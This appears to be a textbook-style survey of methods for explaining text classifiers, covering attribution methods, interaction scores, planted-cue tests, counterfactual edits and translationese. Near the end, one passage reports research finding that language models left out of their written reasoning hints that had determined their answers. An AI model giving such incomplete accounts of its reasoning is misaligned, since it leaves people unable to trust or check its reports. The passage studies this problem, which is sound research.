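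The choice of baseline can even determine whether negation seems to matter. If a developer explains "not bad" against the baseline "not good", "not" gets an attribution of exactly zero, because its embedding is the same in both. The zero is correct, since the phrases differ only in their second word, but the developer might take it to mean that the model ignores "not".

Mathematical proofs do not settle which attribution method to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

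### Layer-wise relevance propagation: tracing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the words. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here *R* is a unit's share of the score, *z* is its activation, *w* is a connection's strength, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit has an activation of 2, made up of contributions of +3 and −1, and its share of the score is 1, it passes back +1.5 and −0.5.

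Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, need extra rules because they also multiply activations together. Attention modules compute weights for how much each word draws on the others, and multiply the words' representations by those weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. Standard LRP treats the attention weights as constants and gives them none of the score, so it can follow what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. A variant called AttnLRP gives the weights half. In a test of whether the methods picked out the subject that a verb agrees with, AttnLRP did better on Llama 3 and standard LRP did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference.

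LRP is fast, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious flaw if the aim is to describe how the output depends on the input, but it matters less to a developer who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its answer.

| Method | Access needed | Computation for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | One run per altered copy, often thousands |
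| SHAP by sampling | Outputs only | About 2,000 runs plus two per word |
| Integrated gradients | Embeddings and gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| LRP | All layers | One forward and one backward pass |

### What the two numbers hide

The Shapley values for "not bad" would be the same for a very different classifier, one that treats "not" as a favourable word worth +0.5 and "bad" as an unfavourable one worth −0.2, and simply adds them. This classifier would also score "not bad" at +0.3, but it would label "not good" favourable because it hasn't learned that "not" reverses what follows. The word scores for "not bad" therefore can't show whether a classifier has learned negation, which is what a linguist would want to know.

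The *interaction* between the words does distinguish them. It is the part of the score that the words produce together, beyond what each produces alone:

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{not})-v(\text{bad})+v(\text{neither})=0.3+0.1+0.8+0=1.2$$

For the classifier that only adds, the interaction is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0. The Shapley values hide the 1.2 interaction because half of it is added to each word, giving −0.1 + 0.6 = +0.5 for "not" and −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 for "bad". Any method that reports only one number per word has to assign the interaction to individual words, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that integrated gradients does not address interactions.

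Other methods score pairs of words directly. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compare several of them:

- The Shapley interaction index computes the expression above for every selection of the other words in the text and averages the results. The Shapley–Taylor index is a variant whose scores add up to the model's score. For "not bad" it gives −0.1 and −0.8 to the single words and +1.2 to the pair.
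- The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another input changes. In the formula with *a* and *b* it is again 1.2. Integrated Hessians averages such values along a path from a baseline.
- Group ablation deletes both words and records how much the score falls. Archipelago first tests which words interact, then scores each group by keeping only that group in the text.

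The group ablation score and Archipelago's final score for "not bad" are both 0.3, because both include the words' separate effects and their interaction. Group ablation would therefore give "awful" and "boring" a high score as a pair even if the model only added their separate effects.

### Recovering grammar from interactions

Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether interaction scores can recover grammatical structure. They needed models that were certain to use a known rule, so they trained small networks to separate well-formed strings of symbols from corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes. For each symbol, they then checked how highly each method ranked the symbol's true partner among the others. A result of 1 means the partner always came first, and random scores give about 0.5.

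In one artificial language, the first two symbols had to be identical. With a baseline of zeros, no method recovered this rule perfectly, and group ablation scored 0.49. When baselines were sampled from either well-formed or corrupted strings, every method that uses a baseline scored 1.00 with at least one of these two types of baseline. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" is therefore too strong.

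The other main language consisted of correctly nested brackets of two types. Group ablation and both Shapley indices scored perfectly or nearly perfectly when each bracket was replaced with its counterpart of the other type, but only between 0.56 and 0.68 with a baseline of zeros. This replacement method doesn't carry over directly to English, because English words have no such counterparts.

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent in the grammatical parse, as an object should with its verb. Group ablation scored best, at 0.757, with a padding symbol as the baseline, but only 0.491, about chance, with words sampled from books. For the Shapley indices, a baseline of zeros worked best, although it had done very poorly on brackets.

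The interactions match English grammar better than chance, but the gap between 0.757 and 1 is hard to interpret. The method may be missing interactions, or RoBERTa may rely on something other than the parse. The match was also only weakly related to RoBERTa's acceptability judgements (correlation of 0.14).

Investigating negation errors is easier than recovering a whole parse because the developer already suspects a particular pair of words, such as "not" and the adjective after it. Four runs of the model are enough to calculate how the two words interact in a given sentence. Given how much the baseline changed these results, the developer should repeat the calculation with at least one other way of removing the words.

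### From words to linguistic categories

Word scores for hundreds of texts are difficult to read, so developers often group them by linguistic category. Shapley values and integrated gradients produce scores that add up to a known total for the whole text, so it is meaningful to sum the scores of all the adjectives, or of all the words in a phrase or sentence. Developers can also remove the whole group at once and see how the prediction changes.

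*Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach with a tool called T-EBAnO. The tool removes all the adjectives, nouns, verbs or adverbs from a text, or one whole sentence, and then removes pairs of these groups. It can also group words that have similar representations inside the model. It scores each removal from −1 to 1 based on how much the probability of the label changes. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the score is about 0.55.

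In one example, BERT correctly labelled a film review as negative. Removing the adjectives gave a score of 0.003 and removing the verbs gave 0.137, so neither seemed to matter much alone. Removing both gave 0.915 and changed the label to positive. As with the words in "not bad", adding up the separate scores would have missed the combined effect of the two word classes.

Across 400 film reviews, removing a single part of speech produced a score of at least 0.5 for 33% of the reviews, and removing a pair did so for 70%. Some of the increase may come from deleting more of the text. Small deletions can also mislead. BERT wrongly labelled another review as negative, and removing "there" in two places corrected the label. BERT may have treated "there" as a sign of a bad review, or it may have responded to the broken sentences the deletion left.

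Some labels can't be attributed to particular words. With a toxicity classifier, removing parts of speech produced a score of at least 0.5 for 98% of toxic comments but only 8% of clean ones. Ventura and colleagues suggest that a comment counts as clean unless something in it is toxic. If so, deletion can explain why the classifier wrongly flagged a harmless comment, but it will do little to explain why the classifier missed an abusive one.

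### Words or sentences

Zafar and colleagues compared explanations that score words with explanations that score whole sentences. They trained two BERT models on the same film reviews, changing only the random starting values. The highest-scoring quarter of the sentences was identical for both models in 53% of reviews, but the highest-scoring quarter of the words never was. This is partly because a review has fewer sentences than words, and two short lists are much more likely to match exactly than two long ones. On the task of spotting promotional Wikipedia articles, word scores were more consistent than sentence scores for all four types of model tested.

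Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label texts in which the most important words or sentences were highlighted. On film reviews, people were right 84% of the time with highlighted sentences, 80% with highlighted words and 87% with no highlighting. On the Wikipedia articles, the figures were 65%, 61% and 62%, respectively. They conclude that sentences are significantly more effective than words, but the difference in accuracy between the two did not meet their threshold for significance on either dataset.

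Sentence scores can help a developer find the right part of a long document. They are of little use for finding a negation error, because "not" and the word it reverses are usually in the same sentence.

### What word pieces and averages distort

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it, and it often splits rare words into several tokens. Adding up the attribution scores of a word's tokens can give a different result from scoring the whole word. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise, and the tokenizer has split one of them into three tokens. Shapley values give each of the four tokens 0.25, so the split word gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.25. Scored as whole words, they would get 0.5 each. Names, dialect spellings and technical terms can therefore seem more important just because they are rare.

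A tokenizer can also separate a negative prefix from its word, for example by splitting "unhappy" into "un" and "happy". The negation is then an interaction between the pieces, and adding up their separate scores hides it. Jumelet and Zuidema left out sentences with split words to avoid having to align the pieces with the parse. Together with a 14-word limit, this removed about 40% of their data.

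Averaging a word's attributions over a corpus can hide its effect. If "not" raises the sentiment score in "not bad" and lowers it by the same amount in "not good", its average attribution is zero and the model appears to ignore it. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation but does not show that "not" can shift the score in either direction. Separate averages for "not" before favourable words and "not" before unfavourable ones are more informative.

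T-EBAnO scores a word across a corpus by adding up its influence wherever it supported the label. The total grows with frequency, so a word with an influence of 0.1 in each of 1,000 reviews scores 100, while a word with an influence of 0.9 in each of 50 reviews scores 45. A second measure subtracts the word's total for the other labels, which removes words that support every label. But it would also remove "not" if "not" supported both labels about equally.

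T-EBAnO also combines forms of a word before counting, which shortens the list. But "study" and "studies" become a single entry, so the list cannot show the verb-ending errors that Ziems and colleagues found with African American Vernacular English.

### Tools for current language models

Several free software libraries compute these scores. One of them, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), works with openly available models, from early BERT versions to Llama 3 and Qwen3. It offers ten attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients but not LRP, and it scores whole words by default because word pieces are hard to interpret. An explanation typically requires 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, and takes seconds. These numbers are much smaller than those in the table above, so developers should check that the scores stay the same when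 they increase the sample.

In Poché and colleagues' comparison, Captum and SHAP also handle both classification and text generation, while Ferret handles only classification and Inseq only generation. When a model generates text, each output word is a separate prediction with its own set of scores, so a developer has to choose which word to explain.

LRP usually requires specialised code for each type of network. Arras and colleagues simplified this by changing a few operations so that ordinary gradient software produces LRP scores. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that such software keeps for any model.

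Poché and colleagues also describe a scenario in which word scores alone would not reveal why a model fails. A developer is debugging an emotion classifier that makes many wrong predictions, even though the highlighted words look sensible. The errors occur because two data sources number the emotions differently.

Developers can't use gradients or LRP on a commercial model that they can reach only through its provider's service, but LIME and SHAP still work if the service returns a probability for each label. Each run is a paid request, and explaining one review can take 2,448 of them. Grouping the text into six phrases reduces this to 64, which is enough to calculate exact Shapley values and all the interactions between phrases.

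If the service returns only a label, the developer can score it as 1 if it matches the label being explained and 0 otherwise, although most deletions will then appear to have no effect. If the model's answers to the same input vary, the developer can send each version repeatedly and use the share of answers that match the label. With 20 repetitions, that share can easily be off by 20 percentage points. An interaction combines four such shares, so its likely error is twice as large.

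## Testing whether a suspected cue really drives the model

Suppose an attribution method gives "not" a high score in most of the sentence pairs that a model wrongly labels "contradiction". The model may depend on "not", or the method may be wrong about what the model depends on. A developer can first check the method on models whose cues they already know, then test how this model responds to "not".

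### Deleting the highlighted words

The usual way to check an attribution method is to delete the words with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. Comprehensiveness is how far the label's probability falls when those words are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. If a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence pair, 0.30 without the highest-scoring words and 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

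In these tests, the probability may fall because texts with missing words are unlike the model's training data, not because the missing words mattered. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared 13 versions of eight attribution methods on inference and found comprehensiveness between 0.28 and 0.32 for all of them. They think that noise from the unnatural texts hides the real differences between methods, and that the tests unfairly favour methods that compute their scores by deleting words.

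Deletion also misleads when a model has two cues for the same answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that gives a positive answer if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the feature wrongly appears useless. The same problem could occur in natural language inference when a hypothesis contains both "never" and "no".

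Checks against a known right answer show that deletion tests can be misleading. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) compared ways to explain a model that counts kick-drum hits in a recording. SHAP scored best on a deletion test but was worst at locating the actual hits.

Deletion tests can also disagree with softer tests. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) reports that comprehensiveness in French was 1.51 times that of a random word ranking for a French-only RoBERTa, but 1.06 times for XLM-R, a multilingual model of the same type. With a softer test, which perturbs each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting it, both models scored 1.10. The multilingual model's explanations therefore look less faithful under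 the deletion test but not under the softer one.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid these problems by planting a cue in the training data and making sure that a model can succeed only by using it. Zhou and colleagues did this with 12,000 beer reviews:

1. They gave each review a random label, so that nothing in the original text could predict it.
2. In reviews labelled positive, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the". In reviews labelled negative, they changed them all to "a".
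3. They trained a classifier and measured its accuracy on held-out reviews.

A model that ignored the articles would be right only about half the time, but the classifier was over 97% accurate. A faithful explanation should therefore attribute its predictions nearly entirely to the articles. Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which some researchers treat as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

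The random labels are important to the design. In an earlier experiment by another group, the background of every dog or bird picture matched its label, and the group assumed that the model relied on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on those pictures could also do well from the animals alone, so nobody could say what a correct explanation would highlight.

Attention was not designed as an attribution method, so its failure is weak evidence about how well LIME or integrated gradients work. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on short and long film reviews and on comments labelled for toxicity. They inserted invented symbols into some of the texts and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, a single symbol determined the label. In a harder version, two symbols appeared together and their order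 determined the label. In another, a symbol determined the label only if a second symbol was also present.

The models trained with the symbols had learned the shortcut. They were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts containing the symbols, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. For the short film reviews, the table gives the share of top-ranked words that were planted symbols, counting only the top word for the single symbol and the top two for the pair. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes a text word by word.

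| Method | BERT, one symbol | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one symbol | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder words as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The simplest method worked best for BERT. It takes the gradient for each number in a word's embedding and computes the length of the resulting vector. Integrated gradients was meant to improve on this plain gradient, but it did worst with the baseline of zeros that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. In the LSTM, however, gradient length found only about half of the ordered pair.

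Small choices within a method matter just as much. When Bastings and colleagues averaged BERT's gradients instead of taking their length, the method's precision on the single symbol in short reviews fell from 0.99 to just over 0.4. Another group that used averages found planted words only 12–13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the averaging. However, gradient length is never negative, so it can show that "not" matters but not which label the word favours.

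These tests are easier than real debugging because the planted symbols had no other meaning and always determined the label, whereas "not" has a proper use and only makes contradiction more likely. A method that finds the symbols could therefore still miss "not", though one that misses them is a poor choice for finding real shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which the developer trains a similar model on a planted cue and checks that the method finds it before using the method to explain the real model. This requires at least one extra training run, but the results above suggest it is worth doing for each type of model.

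In a successful test on speech, Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to recordings labelled "happy" and trained a classifier to recognise emotions. Its AUC for "happy" rose from 0.76 to 0.94. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen happy recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen recording of another emotion, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Bolaños and colleagues explained predictions with a close relative of LIME that silences random stretches of the recording instead of deleting words. Its importance scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. They conclude that the explanations would expose the problem to someone who did not know about the coughs. This is plausible, since anyone who played back the highlighted stretch would hear a cough, but they did not test it with such listeners. In their example, a classifier trained without the added coughs also gave some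 importance to the cough, so a listener could wrongly conclude that it had learned to rely on coughs.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The main reason to use an attribution method for debugging is to discover cues that nobody suspects, so finding such cues is a more important test of the method than confirming known ones. A developer who already suspects that a model relies on "not" can just change the word and see what happens.

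In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this with classifiers for X-rays and dog breeds. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attribution methods could highlight the tag or the stripes in images that contained them, but were unreliable for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for classifiers that did not use it, so a highlighted cue can be a false alarm.

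The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who did not know about the planted signals, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Sound classifiers also received a median rating of 3 with one kind of explanation, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

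Only one group gave the faulty classifiers a median rating below 3, and its median was 2. Adebayo and colleagues had warned this group about the signals and given it a method that measures how much a classifier depends on concepts the user specifies. But a developer who does not suspect the tag would have no reason to specify it as a concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing how well any types of explanation do this. Like the work of Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that rely on a shortcut with explanations of models that do not. A developer usually has only one model and no copy without the shortcut to compare it with, so a detectable difference may be of little practical use.

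The experiments with people used images. Text may be easier in one respect, because a highlighted word already suggests a specific cue, while a highlighted patch of an X-ray needs interpretation. But many cues in language, like the blur in those images, are hard to recognize from highlights. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words partly because they doubted that anyone could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. If a model relies on word overlap, the highlights may fall on ordinary nouns and verbs that look like good evidence.

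### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these failures do not come from poor implementation. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score for the baseline.
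- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a developer wants to use their attributions to decide whether a model would respond to a change in one input. Sensitivity is the lowest probability with which the developer's rule flags a model that does respond. Specificity is the lowest probability with which it clears a model that does not. The theorem states that

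$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

If a rule has at least a 0.8 probability of flagging each responsive model, it cannot guarantee more than a 0.2 probability of clearing an unresponsive one. The developer could get the same guarantee by ignoring the attributions and flagging 80% of models at random.

A model with a single input shows why. Completeness requires the input's attribution to equal the current score minus the baseline score. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the current input is 1. If the score rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat, the attribution is 1, even though a small change to the current input has no effect. If the score instead falls back to 0 after the halfway point, the attribution is 0, even though a small decrease in the input would raise the score. In both cases the attribution correctly measures the total change from the baseline,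 but the developer wanted to know how small changes to the current input affect the score.

The two classifiers for "not bad" in the previous section have a similar problem. "Bad" has a Shapley value of −0.2 in both, but deleting it lowers the score from +0.3 to −0.1 in the classifier that has learned negation and raises it from +0.3 to +0.5 in the one that simply adds the words' effects.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the current input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods explain linear models correctly. The proof covers inputs that vary continuously, but Bilodeau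 and colleagues say it would extend to inputs with more than a few separate values, which would include the choice of a word.

This result concerns guarantees across all possible models, and the models that training produces could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on tabular data and images, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images. Their experiments did not include text, where Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients often ranked planted symbols far above chance. The theorem is a good reason not to treat an attribution as proof that a model depends on a word, but attributions can still suggest words to test.

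### How much explanations disagree

Different attribution methods can give very different answers. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, BERT classified the sentiment of a film review containing the name "Eastwood". Gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score in the review, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients placed it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with favourable reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

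Explanations also change when developers retrain the same model with different random starting values. In a harder version of the beer-review experiment, only the articles in the first half of each review indicated the label. Over 11 runs, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every model was over 97% accurate. In one run they received almost all of the attention, so looking at that run alone would have suggested that attention identifies the cue.

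Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of a speech model on each of several tasks and measured how much the highest-scoring 20% of each recording overlapped across copies. Random scores would overlap by 20%. When the methods scored short slices of sound, LIME was barely more consistent than random scores. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but for most tasks the overlap was no more than 50%.

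Agreement was much higher when the researchers removed whole spoken words and the task was to recognise a command, such as which object the speaker wanted to control. It stayed low for identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender, probably because evidence about a voice is spread across the whole recording. Shen and colleagues assume that the nine copies use much the same evidence, since all averaged at least 99% accuracy. But the copies' predictions agreed only moderately on the recordings that at least one copy got wrong, so some of the differences between explanations may reflect differences between the models. Their experiment measures how consistent explanations are, but unlike the cough experiment, it can't show whether an explanation is correct.

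Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (May 2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose "never" and "no" usually occur together in the training data. One training run may produce a model that depends more on "never", and another run a model that depends more on "no". If a method must always rank one word above the other, its ranking has to change between these runs to be faithful to each model, so it cannot also be stable.

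Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. Averaging is useful for learning what a training procedure tends to produce, but less useful to a developer with one faulty model, because the average doesn't show whether that model depends on "never" or "no".

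Zaman and Belinkov gave multilingual models the same inference pairs in English and in translation, matched the words automatically, and measured how well the attribution scores agreed across languages. When they multiplied the gradient by the embedding, the correlation was 0.72 if they took the length of the resulting vector, but only 0.06 if they averaged its components. LIME scored 0.04. Averaged over all the methods, agreement with English was between 0.36 and 0.41 for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, but only 0.14 for Thai. The models were also less accurate in Thai, so they may have been using different evidence there.

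High agreement across languages doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, although Zaman and Belinkov treat it as a measure of faithfulness. The second-best method in their own results, at 0.70, measures only how strongly each word activates one of the network's layers. It doesn't depend on which label the model chose, so it can't explain the choice.

A method that works on one dataset may fail on another. In the tests with a single planted symbol, gradient length found the symbol in every long film review that the LSTM classified, but in only 37% of toxicity comments. A developer should therefore do the dry run on their own kind of text and model.

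### Changing the cue and nothing else

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. To test a suspected cue in language, the developer makes counterfactual edits that remove the cue but keep the correct label the same. If the cue is "not", the developer has to express the same meaning without the word rather than just delete it.

Suppose the premise is "The shop is open only in the morning", and the model wrongly labels the first hypothesis below a contradiction. All three hypotheses follow from the premise, so the correct label for each is entailment.

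| Version | Hypothesis | Probability of "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The shop is not open in the evening. | 0.81 |
| Without "not" | The shop is closed in the evening. | 0.22 |
| Irrelevant edit | The store is not open during the evening. | 0.76 |

Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.59, and the irrelevant edit lowers it by 0.05. The difference, 0.54, is the estimated effect of the cue in this pair.

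The irrelevant edit is necessary because some models respond to any rewording. It also corrects for how developers choose examples. They usually start with pairs that the model got badly wrong, and in some of these the exact wording happened to push the probability unusually high, so almost any change would tend to lower it. The irrelevant edit should change about as much text as the real one.

One pair is not enough evidence. Suppose that, over 50 pairs, removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.38 on average and the irrelevant edits lower it by 0.08. The average difference is 0.30. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error is 0.35/√50, or about 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.20 to 0.40. The developer can be fairly sure that the model depends on "not" in pairs like these. If the irrelevant edits had lowered the probability by 0.35, the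 problem would be general sensitivity to wording, and adding training data about negation would be the wrong repair.

Probabilities close to 0 or 1 can hide a large effect. In a model with two labels, a fall from 0.999 to 0.990 requires as large a change in the underlying score as a fall from 0.91 to 0.50. Recording the scores as well is worthwhile if the model provides them.

The developer can also reverse the test by adding the cue to texts that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers to establish which ones relied on a planted signal. They added the signal to images that a classifier had not assigned to the signal's associated class, then measured how often the classifier switched to that class. They counted a classifier as reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10%. Many real models probably fall between these limits,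 since they combine a shortcut with proper evidence.

Edits have weaknesses too. In the example, "closed" might affect the model for reasons unrelated to "not", so the developer should try several replacements. Someone who has not seen the model's answers should confirm that the edit hasn't changed the correct label. If an edit has no effect, the model may have a second cue for the same answer, as in Zhou and colleagues' example, so the developer should also try removing the suspected cue together with other likely cues. Some cues, such as the traces that translation leaves in a text, can't be removed by changing one word.

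### Contrast sets, CheckList and HANS

Researchers have published ready-made edits and test sentences, which save the developer from writing everything from scratch.

Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in 2020. To build one, an expert makes small edits to a test item that usually change its correct label. In the shop example, the expert could change the premise to "The shop is open only in the evening" and keep the hypothesis "The shop is not open in the evening", which would change the correct label from entailment to contradiction. A model that responds only to "not" would answer "contradiction" both times and get one of the two right. Contrast sets are therefore often scored for consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. A model that ignores the premise would score zero on sets like this one, where only the premise changes.

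CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues also published in 2020, is a method and a software tool for writing many short tests of a specific ability, such as handling negation. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious label. "The food was not bad" should not come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
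- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "I hated the service" should not make a review more favourable.

A developer can fill templates such as "The [thing] was not [adjective]" with word lists to get hundreds of sentences in minutes, and the failure rate for each ability is easy to interpret. Invariance tests apply counterfactual edits on a large scale, but minimum functionality tests don't identify which cue misled a model when it fails.

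HANS is the test set behind McCoy and colleagues' result on BERT and word overlap. It contains 30,000 inference pairs made from templates, and it targets three heuristics a model might use to decide that a hypothesis follows from a premise:

| Heuristic: the hypothesis follows if it is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
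| an unbroken string of words from the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The hypothesis does follow in half of the pairs. A model that relies entirely on the heuristics would get all of those pairs right and the rest wrong, so its overall accuracy of 50% would hide a consistent error. The heuristics also overlap, because every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence consists only of words from the premise. A model that fails on all three types may therefore be using only lexical overlap.

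These tests cover only the problems their designers anticipated. A model could score perfectly on HANS and still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Template sentences are also simpler and more repetitive than ordinary text, so a model's failure rate on them is not an estimate of its error rate in use. The published sets have been online for years, so a recent language model may have been trained on them. A developer can reduce that risk by writing new sentences with the same design.

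### Asking the model for its reasons

Developers can also ask a language model why it chose a label, but its explanation needs testing too. If it answers that "not" made the sentences conflict, they can ask what label it would have chosen without "not", then remove the word and run the model again to check that prediction.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of this kind by adding hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and running Qwen3-8B with and without them. The design follows a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which models failed to mention such hints in their written reasoning even when the hints had determined their answers. Removing a hint leaves an ordinary question, so this deletion test avoids the problem of unnatural text.

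The researchers selected the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. Without special training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, and it correctly predicted the other answer for 35% of the questions. A copy trained on the results of many such experiments correctly predicted the other answer for 91%. On a stricter score, which also requires the model to state correctly whether the answer changes, training raised the result from 8.9% to 83.4%. The 8.9% probably understates the untrained model's performance, since a model that nearly always predicts "no change" should be right on about half of these questions.

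Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict Qwen's answers from the same data. It reached 58.1% on the stricter score. This suggests that the trained copy of Qwen uses information about its own workings that Llama lacks, although Llama may simply be worse at these questions.

The trained copy learned to predict the effect of one kind of hint, so it may not be able to explain its use of negation. Training it also required the results of the experiments it was learning to predict, so running the edits is less work for a developer with only one suspected cue. Trained self-explanations might be more useful for screening thousands of possible cues, with edits to confirm the most promising ones. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

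## Judging whether a classifier relies on valid linguistic evidence

Edits can establish that a model depends on a cue, but not whether the cue is proper evidence for the task. For that, someone has to say what proper evidence would look like. For many tasks linguists have already described the differences a classifier ought to find, so an analyst can compare the model with their account:

1. Before looking at the model, write down which features linguistic theory predicts for each label, and in which direction.
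2. Measure what the model uses, with attributions or edits.
3. Compare the two.
4. Remove content that should not matter, such as names, and see how much accuracy remains.

Analysts have to make their predictions before they see which words the model relies on most, because afterwards they can usually think of a linguistic reason for some of those words.

### Translated and original German

Translated text differs systematically from text originally written in the same language, and linguists call these differences translationese. According to theory, a translation keeps some patterns of the source language, tends to be simpler and more explicit than an original, and follows the conventions of the target language more strictly. The differences are subtle in professional translations.

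*Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers to distinguish original German from German translated from Spanish, using 42,000 paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of each kind. A support vector machine with 108 hand-made linguistic features, such as the frequency of each word class, was 73.2% accurate. BERT, which was given the text itself, was 92.2% accurate.

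To find out where the 19-point gap came from, the researchers gave each model the other's features. The support vector machine was 92.0% accurate with the features BERT had learned, even after the researchers compressed them to 108 numbers. BERT reached at most 72.8% with only the hand-made features. BERT's advantage therefore comes from what it extracts from the text, which could be linguistic patterns that the hand-made features miss or something unrelated to translation.

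The researchers then used integrated gradients to find the words with the highest average attributions. "Nicaragua", "Colombia" and "Bilbao" counted towards "translated", and "Stuttgart" counted towards "original". These names are a shortcut because they depend on the topic of a speech, and a German member of parliament can talk about Bilbao too. However, a high average doesn't show how much accuracy depends on a word, because the word may occur in only a few paragraphs.

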